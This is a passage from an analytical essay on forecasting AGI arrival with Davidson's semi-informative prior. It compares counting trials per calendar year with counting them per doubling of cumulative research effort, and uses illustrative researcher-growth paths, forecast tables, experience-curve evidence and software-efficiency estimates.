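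The argument for counting only this group is that it carries out the trials that matter. If AGI requires training runs that cost billions of dollars, a university group that studies small models has little chance of building it, however many papers it writes. Paper counts may also miss a growing part of the work at these companies. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but six of those from 2024, while its share of notable models kept rising. This is consistent with companies publishing less of their best research, though citations to the newest papers are still accumulating.

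The case for counting research across the whole field is that ideas come from universities as well as companies. Liang and colleagues note that early advances in deep learning came from the University of Toronto, and that ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures on which many vision systems were trained, came from Stanford. They also measured how unusual each paper's combination of references was, as a rough indicator of novelty, and in 2020 the median for university teams was 2.8 times that for company teams. Unusual references are a weak sign of useful ideas, but a laboratory that builds on published work benefits from all the research behind it, and cumulative effort, R, is meant to measure that stock of research.

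A forecaster who narrows the definition to today's successful topics also relies on hindsight. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword at their five conferences up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The number almost doubled each year after 2023, but many of the researchers had probably switched from other language or vision topics. Research on machine translation in the 2010s led to the methods behind today's language models, so dropping it from the early years would make the later growth look larger than it was.

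If AI is represented only by its most successful companies, their growth should be compared with that of the most successful groups in other fields, which presumably also grew faster than their fields. Davidson's 4.3% describes research fields in general, including their less productive parts. Comparing OpenAI's 78% with 4.3% would make each calendar year worth almost 14 years of typical research if the 78% growth became steady. At 12% growth, a calendar year is worth 2.7 years.

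Much of the dispute is therefore about how much weight to give each group. Suppose the laboratories' effort grows by 50% a year and everyone else's by 9%. If the laboratories supply 2% of effective effort, the total grows by 9.8% in the coming year, but if they supply 30%, it grows by 21%. Nobody has a good way to measure that share. The whole field is the more defensible choice for a per-doubling count that starts in 1956 and uses Davidson's inputs, because those inputs also refer to whole fields. A forecaster who uses the laboratories instead needs a new reference rate and a new estimate of how much relevant work came before them.

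### A range for g since 2012

For the whole field, growth of 9% to 13% a year fits the paper counts and the change in team size. The community around the main machine-learning conferences grew faster. NeurIPS submissions rose by 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, and attendance rose by 24% a year from 2012 to 2025. A forecaster who has not settled on a definition could use a range of 9% to 25%. At those rates, the number of researchers doubled 1.6 to 4.2 times from 2012 to 2025. Davidson's preferred 11% is near the bottom of the range.

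The range does not cover growth at the frontier laboratories alone, which was probably well above 30% a year from 2021 to 2025. It also does not account for inexperienced recruits. Because it relies on published work, it includes secret research at companies only to the extent that their staff attend conferences.

All of these figures count only humans. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models did the rating. If AI labor counts as effort, the effective number of researchers at such companies has recently grown faster than their staff.

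## The two counts compared over AI's history and in forecasts

No yearly series of researcher numbers, r, goes back to 1956, so comparing the per-year and per-doubling counts requires an invented path with round annual growth rates. On this path, r grows by 15% a year to 1974, stays constant to 1980, grows by 20% a year to 1987, shrinks by 5% a year to 1993, grows by 6% a year to 2012 and grows by 20% a year to 2026.

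The path is only illustrative and follows the familiar story of AI's booms and winters. Its halt in the 1970s is probably wrong, since membership of the main American AI society grew by about 20% a year at the time, but a path with two full winters is useful for testing how far a winter can slow the per-doubling count. The rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 20% is an annual rise of 22%. Each date refers to the end of the year, so the path covers 70 years. It starts in steady growth, with cumulative effort, R, also growing by 15% a year.

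### Doublings from 1956 to 2026

Multiplying each growth rate by its number of years and adding the results gives 2.70 + 0 + 1.40 − 0.30 + 1.14 + 2.80 = 7.74. The number of researchers grows by a factor of e^7.74, or about 2,300, which is 11.2 doublings. To reach the 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019, the path would have to start with about 40 researchers, not the ten usually associated with Dartmouth. The starting number doesn't affect the number of doublings, which depends only on ratios.

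The growth rate of R, G, depends on earlier periods, so R has to be calculated one period at a time. From 1956 to 1974, G stays at 15%, so R doubles 0.15 × 18/ln 2 = 3.9 times. Annual research effort doesn't grow in the next six years, so each year adds 15% of the 1974 total. R rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.15 = 1.9, or 0.93 doublings, and G falls to 0.15/1.9 = 7.9%. In the 1980s boom, R rises by a factor of 1 + (0.079/0.20) × (e^1.4 − 1) = 2.21, or 1.14 doublings, and G rises to 14.5%. The same formula gives the other three periods.

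| Period | Years | Growth of r per year | G at the end of the period | Doublings of R | Doublings of R per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1974 | 18 | 15% | 15.0% | 3.90 | 0.22 |
| 1974–1980 | 6 | 0% | 7.9% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1980–1987 | 7 | 20% | 14.5% | 1.14 | 0.16 |
| 1987–1993 | 6 | −5% | 6.1% | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 1993–2012 | 19 | 6% | 6.0% | 1.67 | 0.09 |
| 2012–2026 | 14 | 20% | 17.5% | 2.50 | 0.18 |
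| Total | 70 | | | 10.9 | 0.16 |

The per-doubling count keeps rising during the winters, but more slowly. Between 1987 and 1993 the number of researchers falls by 26%, yet R grows by 75%, because the remaining researchers keep adding to a total that is still only a few years' work. The number of doublings per year is almost the same in the 1970s winter as in the boom that follows, though researcher growth is zero in the winter and 20% in the boom, because G falls from 15% to 8% during the winter and climbs back during the boom.

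R doubles most slowly in the quiet period from 1993 to 2012, only 1.7 times in 19 years, though for most of that time nobody would have spoken of a collapse. To compare the three slow periods, we can replace each in turn with growth of 15% a year and leave the other rates alone. This adds 1.3 doublings to the total by 2026 for 1974–1980, 1.7 for 1987–1993 and 2.3 for 1993–2012. The two winters together account for more lost doublings than the quiet period, and each lost more per year, but neither lasted long enough to lose as many on its own.

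The surge in researcher numbers after 2012 appears late in R. Researcher numbers double four times in these 14 years, but R doubles only two and a half times. G does not pass its 70-year average of about 11% until 2018, or 15% until 2022. R's ninth doubling, which ends in 2017, takes almost ten years, while the first took less than five, even though researcher numbers grow by 20% a year for about half of the ninth. Over the whole surge, R doubles less often than it did before 1974, when researcher numbers grew more slowly.

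### The total and the current pace

If researcher numbers had grown smoothly to the same end point, the rate would have been 7.74/70, or 11.1% a year, and R would have doubled 11.2 times. On the uneven path, R doubles 10.9 times. The difference comes entirely from G, the growth rate of R, at the two ends. G starts at 15% and ends at 17.5%, so R doubles log2(17.5/15) = 0.2 times fewer than r.

The order of events has a larger effect on the present pace. If the surge had come first, with 20% growth from 1993 to 2007 and then 6% growth for 19 years, the field would be exactly as large in 2026, and R would have doubled 12.1 times instead of 10.9. But G would now be 7.6% instead of 17.5%, so the next doubling would take much longer. The size of the field in 1956 and today is enough to estimate the number of past trials fairly well, but estimating how fast new ones are arriving also requires the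 recent history.

### The counts converted to the same unit

At Davidson's reference growth rate, each doubling counts as 16.5 years of research in a typical field. The 10.9 doublings since 1956 therefore count as 180 typical years, compared with 70 calendar years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the update formula converts both counts into the probability that someone at the start of each period would have given to AGI arriving within it, had they known how researcher numbers would change.

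| Period | Calendar years | Equivalent years in a typical field | Chance of AGI within the period, per-year count | Chance of AGI within the period, per-doubling count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1974 | 18 | 64 | 5.7% | 17.7% |
| 1974–1980 | 6 | 15 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 1980–1987 | 7 | 19 | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 1987–1993 | 6 | 13 | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 1993–2012 | 19 | 27 | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 2012–2026 | 14 | 41 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
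| Whole period | 70 | 180 | 19% | 38% |

The per-doubling count gives the higher chance in every row, including the winters, because G never falls below the reference rate. The lowest value of G on this path is about 6%. The gap is largest before 1974 and almost disappears between 1993 and 2012, when the two chances differ by less than one percentage point. A forecaster who compared the counts in the 2000s could reasonably have thought the choice between them hardly mattered.

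### Forecasts for 2027 to 2036

The forecasts assume that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026. Davidson's definition of AGI requires, among other things, that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same tasks. A collection of specialized systems would qualify if together they met the definition.

The figures below are outputs of the update formula, m/(b + n + m). They are not estimates of when AGI will arrive, because the formula does not account for what AI systems can do. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, b is 299 years or 18.2 doublings.

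The per-year count has 70 failed years and ten to come, so its forecast is 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%. The per-doubling forecast depends on how the number of researchers changes. If it keeps growing by 20% a year, R grows by a factor of 1 + (0.175/0.20) × (e² − 1) = 6.6 by the end of 2036, which is 2.7 doublings. If it stops growing, each year adds 17.5% of the 2026 total, and R grows by a factor of 2.75, or 1.5 doublings.

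| Count and assumption | Failed trials, n | Trials from 2027 to 2036, m | b | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | 70 | 10 | 299 | 2.6% |
| Per doubling, smooth growth of 11.1% throughout | 11.2 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 5.2% |
| Per doubling, 20% growth continues | 10.9 | 2.7 | 18.2 | 8.6% |
| Per doubling, researcher numbers stop growing in 2026 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 | 4.8% |

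Switching from the per-year count to the per-doubling count raises the forecast by adding future trials and lowers it by adding past failures. With 20% growth, the next ten years count as 45 typical years, which alone would raise the forecast from 2.6% to 10.8%. But the past 70 years count as 180, and the extra failures bring the forecast down to 8.6%. The extra failures alone would have lowered it from 2.6% to 2.0%. The increase in future trials has the larger effect because b is still bigger than n.

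If the number of researchers stopped growing, the forecast would be nearly the same as with smooth growth at 11% a year. After the surge, R equals 5.7 years of work by the current number of researchers, so it would double in that time even without growth. If the number of researchers instead shrank by 5% a year for the whole decade, the forecast would be 4.1%, still above the per-year figure. For it to fall to 2.6%, about three-fifths of all AI researchers would have to leave at the start of 2027 and not be replaced.

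The per-doubling count also responds immediately to a jump in the workforce. If AI systems doubled the effective number of researchers at the start of 2027, and that number then continued to grow 20% a year, the per-doubling forecast would rise from 8.6% to 11.0%, while the per-year forecast would stay at 2.6%.

Both forecasts for 2036 have fallen over time. The per-year count gave 4.2% at the end of 2020. Since then, its numerator has shrunk from 16 to 10, while its denominator has stayed at 379 because each year without AGI moves one trial from m to n. On the illustrative path, with 20% growth until 2036, the per-doubling count would have given 12.9% at the end of 2020.

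These numbers are much lower than most current forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarize such forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. They report that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s, and that the latest large expert survey they cite has a median of 2047. The forecasts use various definitions, some less demanding than Davidson's, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For the formula to give even odds by the end of 2036, R would have to double 29 times in ten years, growing more than 500 million-fold.

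The gap arises mainly because the other methods use evidence that the formula excludes. In 2021 Davidson thought that leaving out this evidence made his near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of the time were far from AGI. Epoch AI repeated the criticism in its 2022 guide. Systems have improved greatly since then, and Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts by several methods have moved earlier. Leaving out the evidence may therefore now make the near-term figures too low.

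### Changing the past to fit the record

The illustrative path differs from the record in several places, and correcting them one at a time shows which matter. The clearest case is the halt in growth from 1974 to 1980. Replacing it with growth of 20% a year leaves more researchers in every later year and raises the number of doublings since 1956 from 10.9 to 12.7.

Growth of 6% a year from 1993 to 2012 may also be too low. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) finds that the annual number of distinct authors in computer science grew by 10.6% a year, from 4,865 to 35,725, which takes about 20 years at that rate. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) also finds continuous growth in authors, with a spurt that began in the late 1980s, as the market for expert systems collapsed. Both papers cover all of computer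 science, and AI could have grown more slowly than other branches during its winter. But the number of AI papers probably grew by about 11% a year in the same period, so 10% is a reasonable alternative to 6%.

The surge may have started later than 2012. Li and colleagues found that the number of papers in all five AI subfields they studied began to grow much faster after 2015, and the number of authors rose markedly from the same year. Their papers come from leading conferences, which can accept more work only when organizers enlarge their programs, so the change may lag behind the arrival of new researchers. Starting the 20% growth in 2015 tests the other extreme.

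The fifth row changes everything at once to match the evidence for the whole field, with growth of 20% to 1987, 5% to 1993, 10% to 2012 and 11% since. The last row keeps the original rates but puts the surge before the quiet years. Each forecast assumes that the final growth rate continues to 2036.

| Path of researcher numbers | Doublings of R, 1956–2026 | G at the end of 2026 | Per-doubling forecast for 2027–2036 |
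|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative path | 10.9 | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| 20% growth from 1974 to 1980 | 12.7 | 17.7% | 8.1% |
| 10% growth from 1993 to 2012 | 11.9 | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% growth from 2015 instead of 2012 | 10.5 | 15.9% | 8.3% |
| Rates that fit the whole field | 15.2 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| Surge before the quiet years | 12.1 | 7.6% | 3.3% |

Corrections to the distant past barely change the forecast. Removing the first winter lowers it by half a percentage point, so the dispute over whether the 1970s were a winter matters little here. Growth since 2012 matters far more. The path that fits the whole field has the most past doublings and a slow current pace, and its forecast is about half that of the illustrative path.

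### How much the surge rate matters

Published evidence supports growth of 9% to 13% a year for the whole field since 2012, and up to about 25% for the community around the leading conferences. The table keeps the illustrative path up to 2012 and changes the growth rate after that. Its 9% and 12% rates correspond to annual rises of 9.4% and 12.7%, so they roughly cover the range for the whole field. Only a few frontier laboratories have grown as fast as the rate in the 30% row.

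| Growth of r since 2012 | G at the end of 2026 | Forecast for 2027–2036 if that growth continues | Forecast if researcher numbers stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (no surge) | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 9% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 12% | 10.1% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 12.3% | 6.0% |

Without a surge, the two counts nearly agree. The per-doubling forecast is 3.0% if 6% growth continues and 2.4% if growth stops, compared with a per-year forecast of 2.6%. The two forecasts are equal when researcher growth since 2012 is about 4.8% a year, which is slightly above the reference rate because the per-doubling count includes more past failures. At 12% growth, the per-doubling forecast is twice the per-year forecast, and at 20% it is more than three times as high.

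The whole-field and conference evidence therefore lead to different forecasts. Counting every AI researcher gives about 4% or 5%, while counting the conference community gives 8% or more. Part of that difference depends on how long the surge lasts. Growth of 20% a year until 2036 would turn the 22,400 published researchers of 2019 into about 670,000. This is possible, but the field would have to keep recruiting at a rate it has sustained for only a short time. Growth of 30% a year would bring the total to 3.7 million.

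Raising the rate from 20% to 30% adds 1.5 doublings to the coming decade but also 1.3 to the past, so the forecast rises by less than half.

### How much the first-trial probability matters

Davidson preferred first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100 when each trial is a calendar year, but he considered 1/3000 and 1/50 the most extreme values that anyone could easily defend. The table covers this wider range.

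| First-trial probability per year | Per-year count | Per doubling, growth stops in 2026 | Per doubling, smooth growth | Per doubling, 20% growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 16.4% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.9% | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The choice of count changes the forecast by the largest factor for someone who thought AGI would be very hard. With 20% growth, the per-doubling forecast of AGI by 2036 is about twice the per-year forecast at a first-trial probability of 1/50 and more than four times as high at 1/3000. The ratio approaches 4.5 as the first-trial probability falls, because past failures then hardly affect either forecast. The gap in percentage points shrinks instead, from almost nine points at 1/50 to about one at 1/3000, where both forecasts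 are very low.

If AGI seemed so easy at the outset that b is close to zero, the per-year and smooth-growth forecasts both approach the same upper limit, now 10/80, or 12.5%. If growth stops in 2026, the per-doubling forecast approaches 11.8%, slightly below the per-year forecast. Only the surge path still gives a clearly higher forecast than the per-year count, at 19.9%.

The first-trial probability usually affects the forecast more than the choice of count does. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the per-year forecast by six and the surge forecast by almost four, while switching counts at a fixed first-trial probability changes the forecast by a factor of about two to four, even with 20% growth. Davidson likewise found that the first-trial probability was the most important of his inputs and the hardest to determine.

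The start date affects the per-doubling forecast more than the per-year forecast. Counting failures only from the end of 2000 raises the per-year forecast from 2.6% to 3.0%. It raises the surge forecast from 8.6% to 11.1%, because more than seven of the 10.9 doublings fall before that date. Davidson's own results, which cover 2021 to 2036 and use high-end inputs, show the same pattern. Starting in 2000 raises his forecast from 9% to 12% when trials are calendar years, and from 15% to 25% when they are increases in researcher-years.

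Doubling the reference growth rate to 8.6% a year, as Davidson did in his test, raises b from 18.2 to 35.6 doublings. The forecast assuming continued 20% growth then falls from 8.6% to 5.5%, and the forecast assuming no further growth falls from 4.8% to 3.0%, close to the 2.6% from the per-year count.

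## Whether past data can show which count is right

The per-year and per-doubling counts give forecasts for 2036 that differ by a factor of two to four, so it would help to know which has described the past better. The absence of AGI so far is weak evidence for the per-year count. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the illustrative path of researcher numbers, a forecaster in 1956 would have put the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 at 81% on the per-year count and 62% on the per-doubling count. Someone who began with equal confidence in both counts should now put 56% on the per-year count. The shift is larger for people who expected AGI to be easy. The per-year count would get 62% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 52% with 1/1000. Davidson adjusts the weights of his own models in the same way, which reduces the influence of those that gave AGI by 2020 a higher probability.

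Fields with measured progress could give better evidence. If each 1% rise in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, the question is whether technology advances by a constant percentage per year or per doubling of cumulative effort. When cumulative effort grows at a constant percentage rate, every doubling takes equally long, so a field that shows one pattern also shows the other.

### Sahal's identity

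Researchers who study manufacturing costs have faced the same difficulty for decades. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an airplane falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a relationship known as Wright's law or the experience curve. Costs might instead fall by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production. Lafond and colleagues call this Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips.

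Suppose that the cost C falls at a continuous rate u while cumulative production Z grows at a continuous rate z. After t years,

C = C0 × e^(−ut) and Z = Z0 × e^(zt).

Solving the equation for Z gives t = ln(Z/Z0)/z, and putting this into the equation for C gives

C = C0 × (Z/Z0)^(−u/z).

Costs therefore follow a power law in cumulative production, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two growth rates. Sahal pointed out this identity in 1979. It holds whether production lowers costs, time lowers costs or something else drives both.

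Solar panels, for example, fell in price at a continuous rate of 12.1% a year over 41 years, while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. The ratio of these rates is 0.38, which is also the exponent Lafond and colleagues got when they estimated it directly from prices and production. Because production doubled every 2.2 years, an analyst can correctly say either that panels got 11% cheaper every year or that they got 23% cheaper with every doubling of production.

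The identity carries over to research if the level of technology replaces cost and cumulative effort, R, replaces cumulative production.

### Forecasts for 51 technologies

Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on their 51 products and technologies. For each past date, they fitted both laws to the previous six years of data, forecast costs in the following years, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They gave Wright's law an advantage by basing its forecasts on actual later production, which a real forecaster would not know.

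Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For the median technology, yearly changes in cost deviate from the trend with a standard deviation of 6 to 7 percentage points under either law. The paper's formula for errors under steady growth implies that a ten-year forecast from six years of data has a standard deviation about 5.5 times as large, or roughly 36 points on a logarithmic scale. An error of one standard deviation would leave the actual cost about 43% above the forecast or 30% below it. With errors this large, a small difference between the laws is hard to detect.

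The formula also shows that variation in the growth of cumulative production would separate them. Part of the error comes from estimating the trend from only a few years of data. Under Wright's law, this part is smaller if growth varied during those years, because the forecaster can then see how costs responded. For vinyl acetate, an industrial chemical, cumulative production grew by 12.9% a year with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which reduces this part of the error variance by 0.6%. For titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, growth averaged 24.1% with a standard deviation of 19.6 points, and the reduction is 40%. Most of the 51 records resemble vinyl acetate, because accumulation smooths out changes in yearly production.

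In nine of the records, the growth of cumulative production had a standard deviation above ten points. If experience caused costs to fall, Wright's law should fit these records clearly better than the time trend does. It fits better in five, including titanium sponge, solar panels and transistors, while the time trend fits better in the other four (hard disks, laser diodes, wind turbines and polystyrene). Nine records are few, and in most of them growth fluctuated around a rapid rate, which is a weaker test than a lasting change of pace.

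Earlier studies also disagree. According to Lafond and colleagues, Alberth found in 2008 that experience forecast costs far better than time did. Magee and co-authors found in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where the yearly number of patents did not grow exponentially. Patents are closer to research than factory output is, so this result favors the per-year count, although cumulative patents can grow smoothly even when the yearly number does not.

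### American production in the Second World War

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies a sharper break in growth, American military production during World War II. Output rose enormously, leveled off and then fell, so cumulative production tracked time less closely than usual.

The war also reduced a problem of reverse causality. In an ordinary market, lower prices increase sales, so cumulative production and cost can be linked even if manufacturers learn nothing from experience. Wartime demand depended mainly on battlefield needs. For example, monthly production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and fell sharply by the spring of 1944, but the labor needed for each car continued to decline.

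The three economists assembled monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for ten categories of War Department contracts. They then estimated how much of each month's fall in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much with time alone. The contract-price results leave out three categories, one with rising prices and two that were totals.

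| What they measured | Average fall in cost per month | Fall with each doubling of cumulative production | Fall per month with time alone | Share of the fall that came with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time contributed roughly equally. The abstract of the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also gives the two factors "roughly similar proportions". If this is right, neither law is correct on its own.

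Time and cumulative production were still correlated, however, at 81% for labor hours, 59% for unit costs and 86% for contract prices, compared with more than 90% in an earlier study of the chemical industry. For contract prices, neither time nor experience had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero when the economists included both. When they gave each category its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though it remained for labor hours. They also had to guess how much of each product manufacturers had made before the war. Other guesses often increased the share due to time, but the economists found no plausible one that raised it above about 70%.

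In a separate 1999 study of Boeing's Seattle plant, Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of savings because productivity stopped improving when the plant cut its output of B-17 bombers. The wartime economists acknowledge this result but report that it does not hold in their data.

The equal shares also depend on how fast cumulative production grew. In the contract-price data it grew by 3.5% a month. If it had grown by 10% a year, with the same effect per doubling and the same time trend, time would have accounted for 82% of the fall instead of 54%. For a research field growing at a few percent a year, the wartime estimates would imply that almost all progress comes with time. But the price trend of nearly 5% a year probably reflects new factories and the mobilization of the whole economy, which would not continue in peacetime. So the split cannot be applied to research, although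 the evidence that both factors mattered may still be relevant.

The time trend also includes the effects of everything else that improved over the same months, such as advances in other industries and the work of people outside the plant, so it doesn't isolate the effect of time itself. If a forecaster finds that progress depends on time, it may actually depend on research that nobody counted.

### Steady growth in research

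The best-known evidence on research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. One of them is Charles Jones, whose model supports the per-doubling count. Davidson took his reference growth rate of 4.3% a year from the paper's data. At that rate, the effective number of American researchers rose more than thirtyfold between 1930 and 2014, while productivity growth did not speed up.

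Like Jones's earlier findings, this is evidence against counting each researcher-year as an equal trial, but it cannot show which of the other two counts is right. Suppose that technology improves by 2% a year while cumulative effort grows by 4.3%. Effort then doubles every 16.5 years, and technology improves by 39% with each doubling. This steady growth fits both the view that only time matters and the view that only doublings matter.

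Comparing fields might help, since research effort grows at very different rates in different fields. If doublings drive progress, a field whose effort grows by 8% a year should improve faster than a similar field at 1%. But similar fields are hard to find. Estimates of how much a doubling of research improves a technology range from less than one doubling of performance for chess programs to about seven for computing hardware. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of different growth rates.

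### Whether AI progress sped up after 2012

AI has the kind of break this test needs, because researcher numbers grew faster after 2012. On the illustrative path, G, the growth rate of R, rises from 6% in 2012 to 17.5% in 2026. If progress depends on doublings of R, it should now be almost three times as fast as in 2012. If researcher numbers grew by 12% a year instead of 20%, G would be about 10% in 2026 and progress about 1.7 times as fast as in 2012. The increase should be gradual in both cases. If progress depends only on time, it should not have sped up.

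Testing this requires a measure of AI progress that covers the years before and after 2012, but the common ones start in 2012. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, collects several measures of software efficiency, meaning how little computing power a program needs to reach a given level of performance. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency in training language models doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

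For a longer comparison, Forethought cites a study of computer algorithms of all kinds over several decades. On large problems, the median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year, a doubling time of 34 months. Language models have improved about four times as fast. The per-doubling count predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison is poor because classes of algorithm vary so much. Nearly half hardly improved at all, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year, so language models could belong to a fast-improving class.

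Computing power makes the test even harder. Davidson estimates that its price fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, which means it halved about every 21 months. From 2012 to 2018, spending on the largest training runs also rose more than tenfold every two years. The computing power available for AI therefore began to grow faster at about the same time as the number of researchers. If AI as a whole has improved faster since 2012, either change could be the cause.

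Economists long treated the wartime building of Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ship, as a clear example of workers learning from experience. Thompson later collected better data on the shipyards' equipment and found that most of the gain in labor productivity came from more capital.

Measures of software efficiency hold the finished system's computing power constant, but they don't remove the effect of computing power on research. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and they could run more and larger ones each year. Some methods may also work, or be worth looking for, only at a scale that was previously impractical.

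Some of the growth in the number of researchers was also a result of progress, because deep learning's early successes drew students and companies into the field. The war largely removed this problem for cost data, but nothing comparable has removed it for AI.

### Software progress per doubling of research

Several analysts have nevertheless estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The estimates that Forethought collected vary widely.

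| Field | Doublings of performance per doubling of cumulative research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, in data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |
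| Computing hardware | About 7 |

The range for image recognition runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and does not include uncertainty about whether the number of researchers in the field is a good measure of research effort. Forethought derived the figure for algorithms in general by dividing 28% annual improvement by roughly 7% annual growth in programmers and computer science degrees, and advises treating the result with great caution. The two hardware figures measure declines in the cost of computing power, and Forethought warns that they may be somewhat too high.

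Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. This is above the estimate for image recognition because it also counts improvements that researchers make after training, such as better prompting, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss. All the estimates come from years in which computing power was growing, so Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for research with a fixed amount of hardware. Nobody has measured how large this adjustment should be.

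The measure of research effort matters just as much. Davidson used the same 44-fold gain in image recognition, which is 5.5 doublings, and assumed that AI research had grown by 11% a year. Cumulative research would then have doubled about once in those seven years, giving 5.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research. Epoch's estimate for the same field is 1.4, even though it found faster gains in efficiency, with a doubling time of nine months. Most of the difference probably comes from Epoch's measure of research, the number of researchers in image recognition, which must have grown much faster than Davidson's 11%.

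These figures cannot show that progress follows doublings, because they were calculated by assuming that it does. Dividing software progress by the growth of research always gives a number, even if time was the real cause. Forethought defends the assumption with the experience curves of manufacturing, the long record of economic growth, and the exponential growth of both AI efficiency and AI research. Growth was steady in all three cases, so time would fit equally well. Forethought calls most of its support for the assumption speculative or indirect and accepts that the relationship may be an artifact.

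A better test would be a large change in research effort while computing power stayed the same. Forethought considers such a case, in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. If progress depended only on time, the extra researchers would make no difference. If it depends on cumulative research, the pace depends on how many times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If software doubles 0.7 times, each software doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. If it doubles three times, each takes about 63% as long, and progress accelerates until it nears physical limits. Progress speeds up when this number is above one and slows down when it is below one, and Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 includes both cases.

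### The case for each count

The per-year count ignores how much work people did. On the illustrative path, the number of researchers rises about 2,300-fold between 1956 and 2026, yet the count gives both years the same weight. The wartime data on labor hours are hard to reconcile with a pure time trend, since experience accounted for two-thirds of the gain and its effect remained after most of the changes the economists made to their method. If anything similar holds for research, a year with more researchers should count for more.

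The per-year count has the advantage of not needing estimates of researcher numbers, which are unreliable for most of AI's history. It also includes other things that advance over time, such as cheaper computers and discoveries in neighboring fields, without measuring them. Davidson adds that some forecasters may have already considered growing effort when they chose their chance per year, for example by relying on past achievements in unusually fast-growing fields. For them, switching to doublings would count the growth twice. He tried to avoid this in his own estimate and did not consider it a significant problem there.

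The per-doubling count uses more information, and it gives a sensible answer when research speeds up or stops. Its main weakness is leaving out any benefit from spreading work over time. Some research has to happen in sequence because each result determines the next experiment. Training one of the largest AI systems can take several months, and adding people does not shorten that by much. Forethought replies that efficiency gains could shorten the wait, since a 30-fold improvement could let a lab train a system ten times larger in a third of the time.

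Davidson gave equal weight to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, because he found the argument for simplicity about as persuasive as the argument for using more information. The two counts discussed here give forecasts of 2.6% and 8.6% for 2027 to 2036. Their average is 5.2% when they are weighted 56% and 44% to allow for the absence of AGI so far.

A forecaster who thinks that both time and effort contribute can instead combine them within each trial. Suppose that in a typical field half of all progress comes with time and half with doublings of effort. The 70 calendar years since 1956 would count as 180 typical years if only effort mattered, so they count as 125, the average of 70 and 180. The next ten years count as 27.5, and the forecast is 27.5/(299 + 125 + 27.5), or 6.1%. The forecast is 7.4% if time accounts for a quarter of progress and 4.5% if it accounts for three-quarters.
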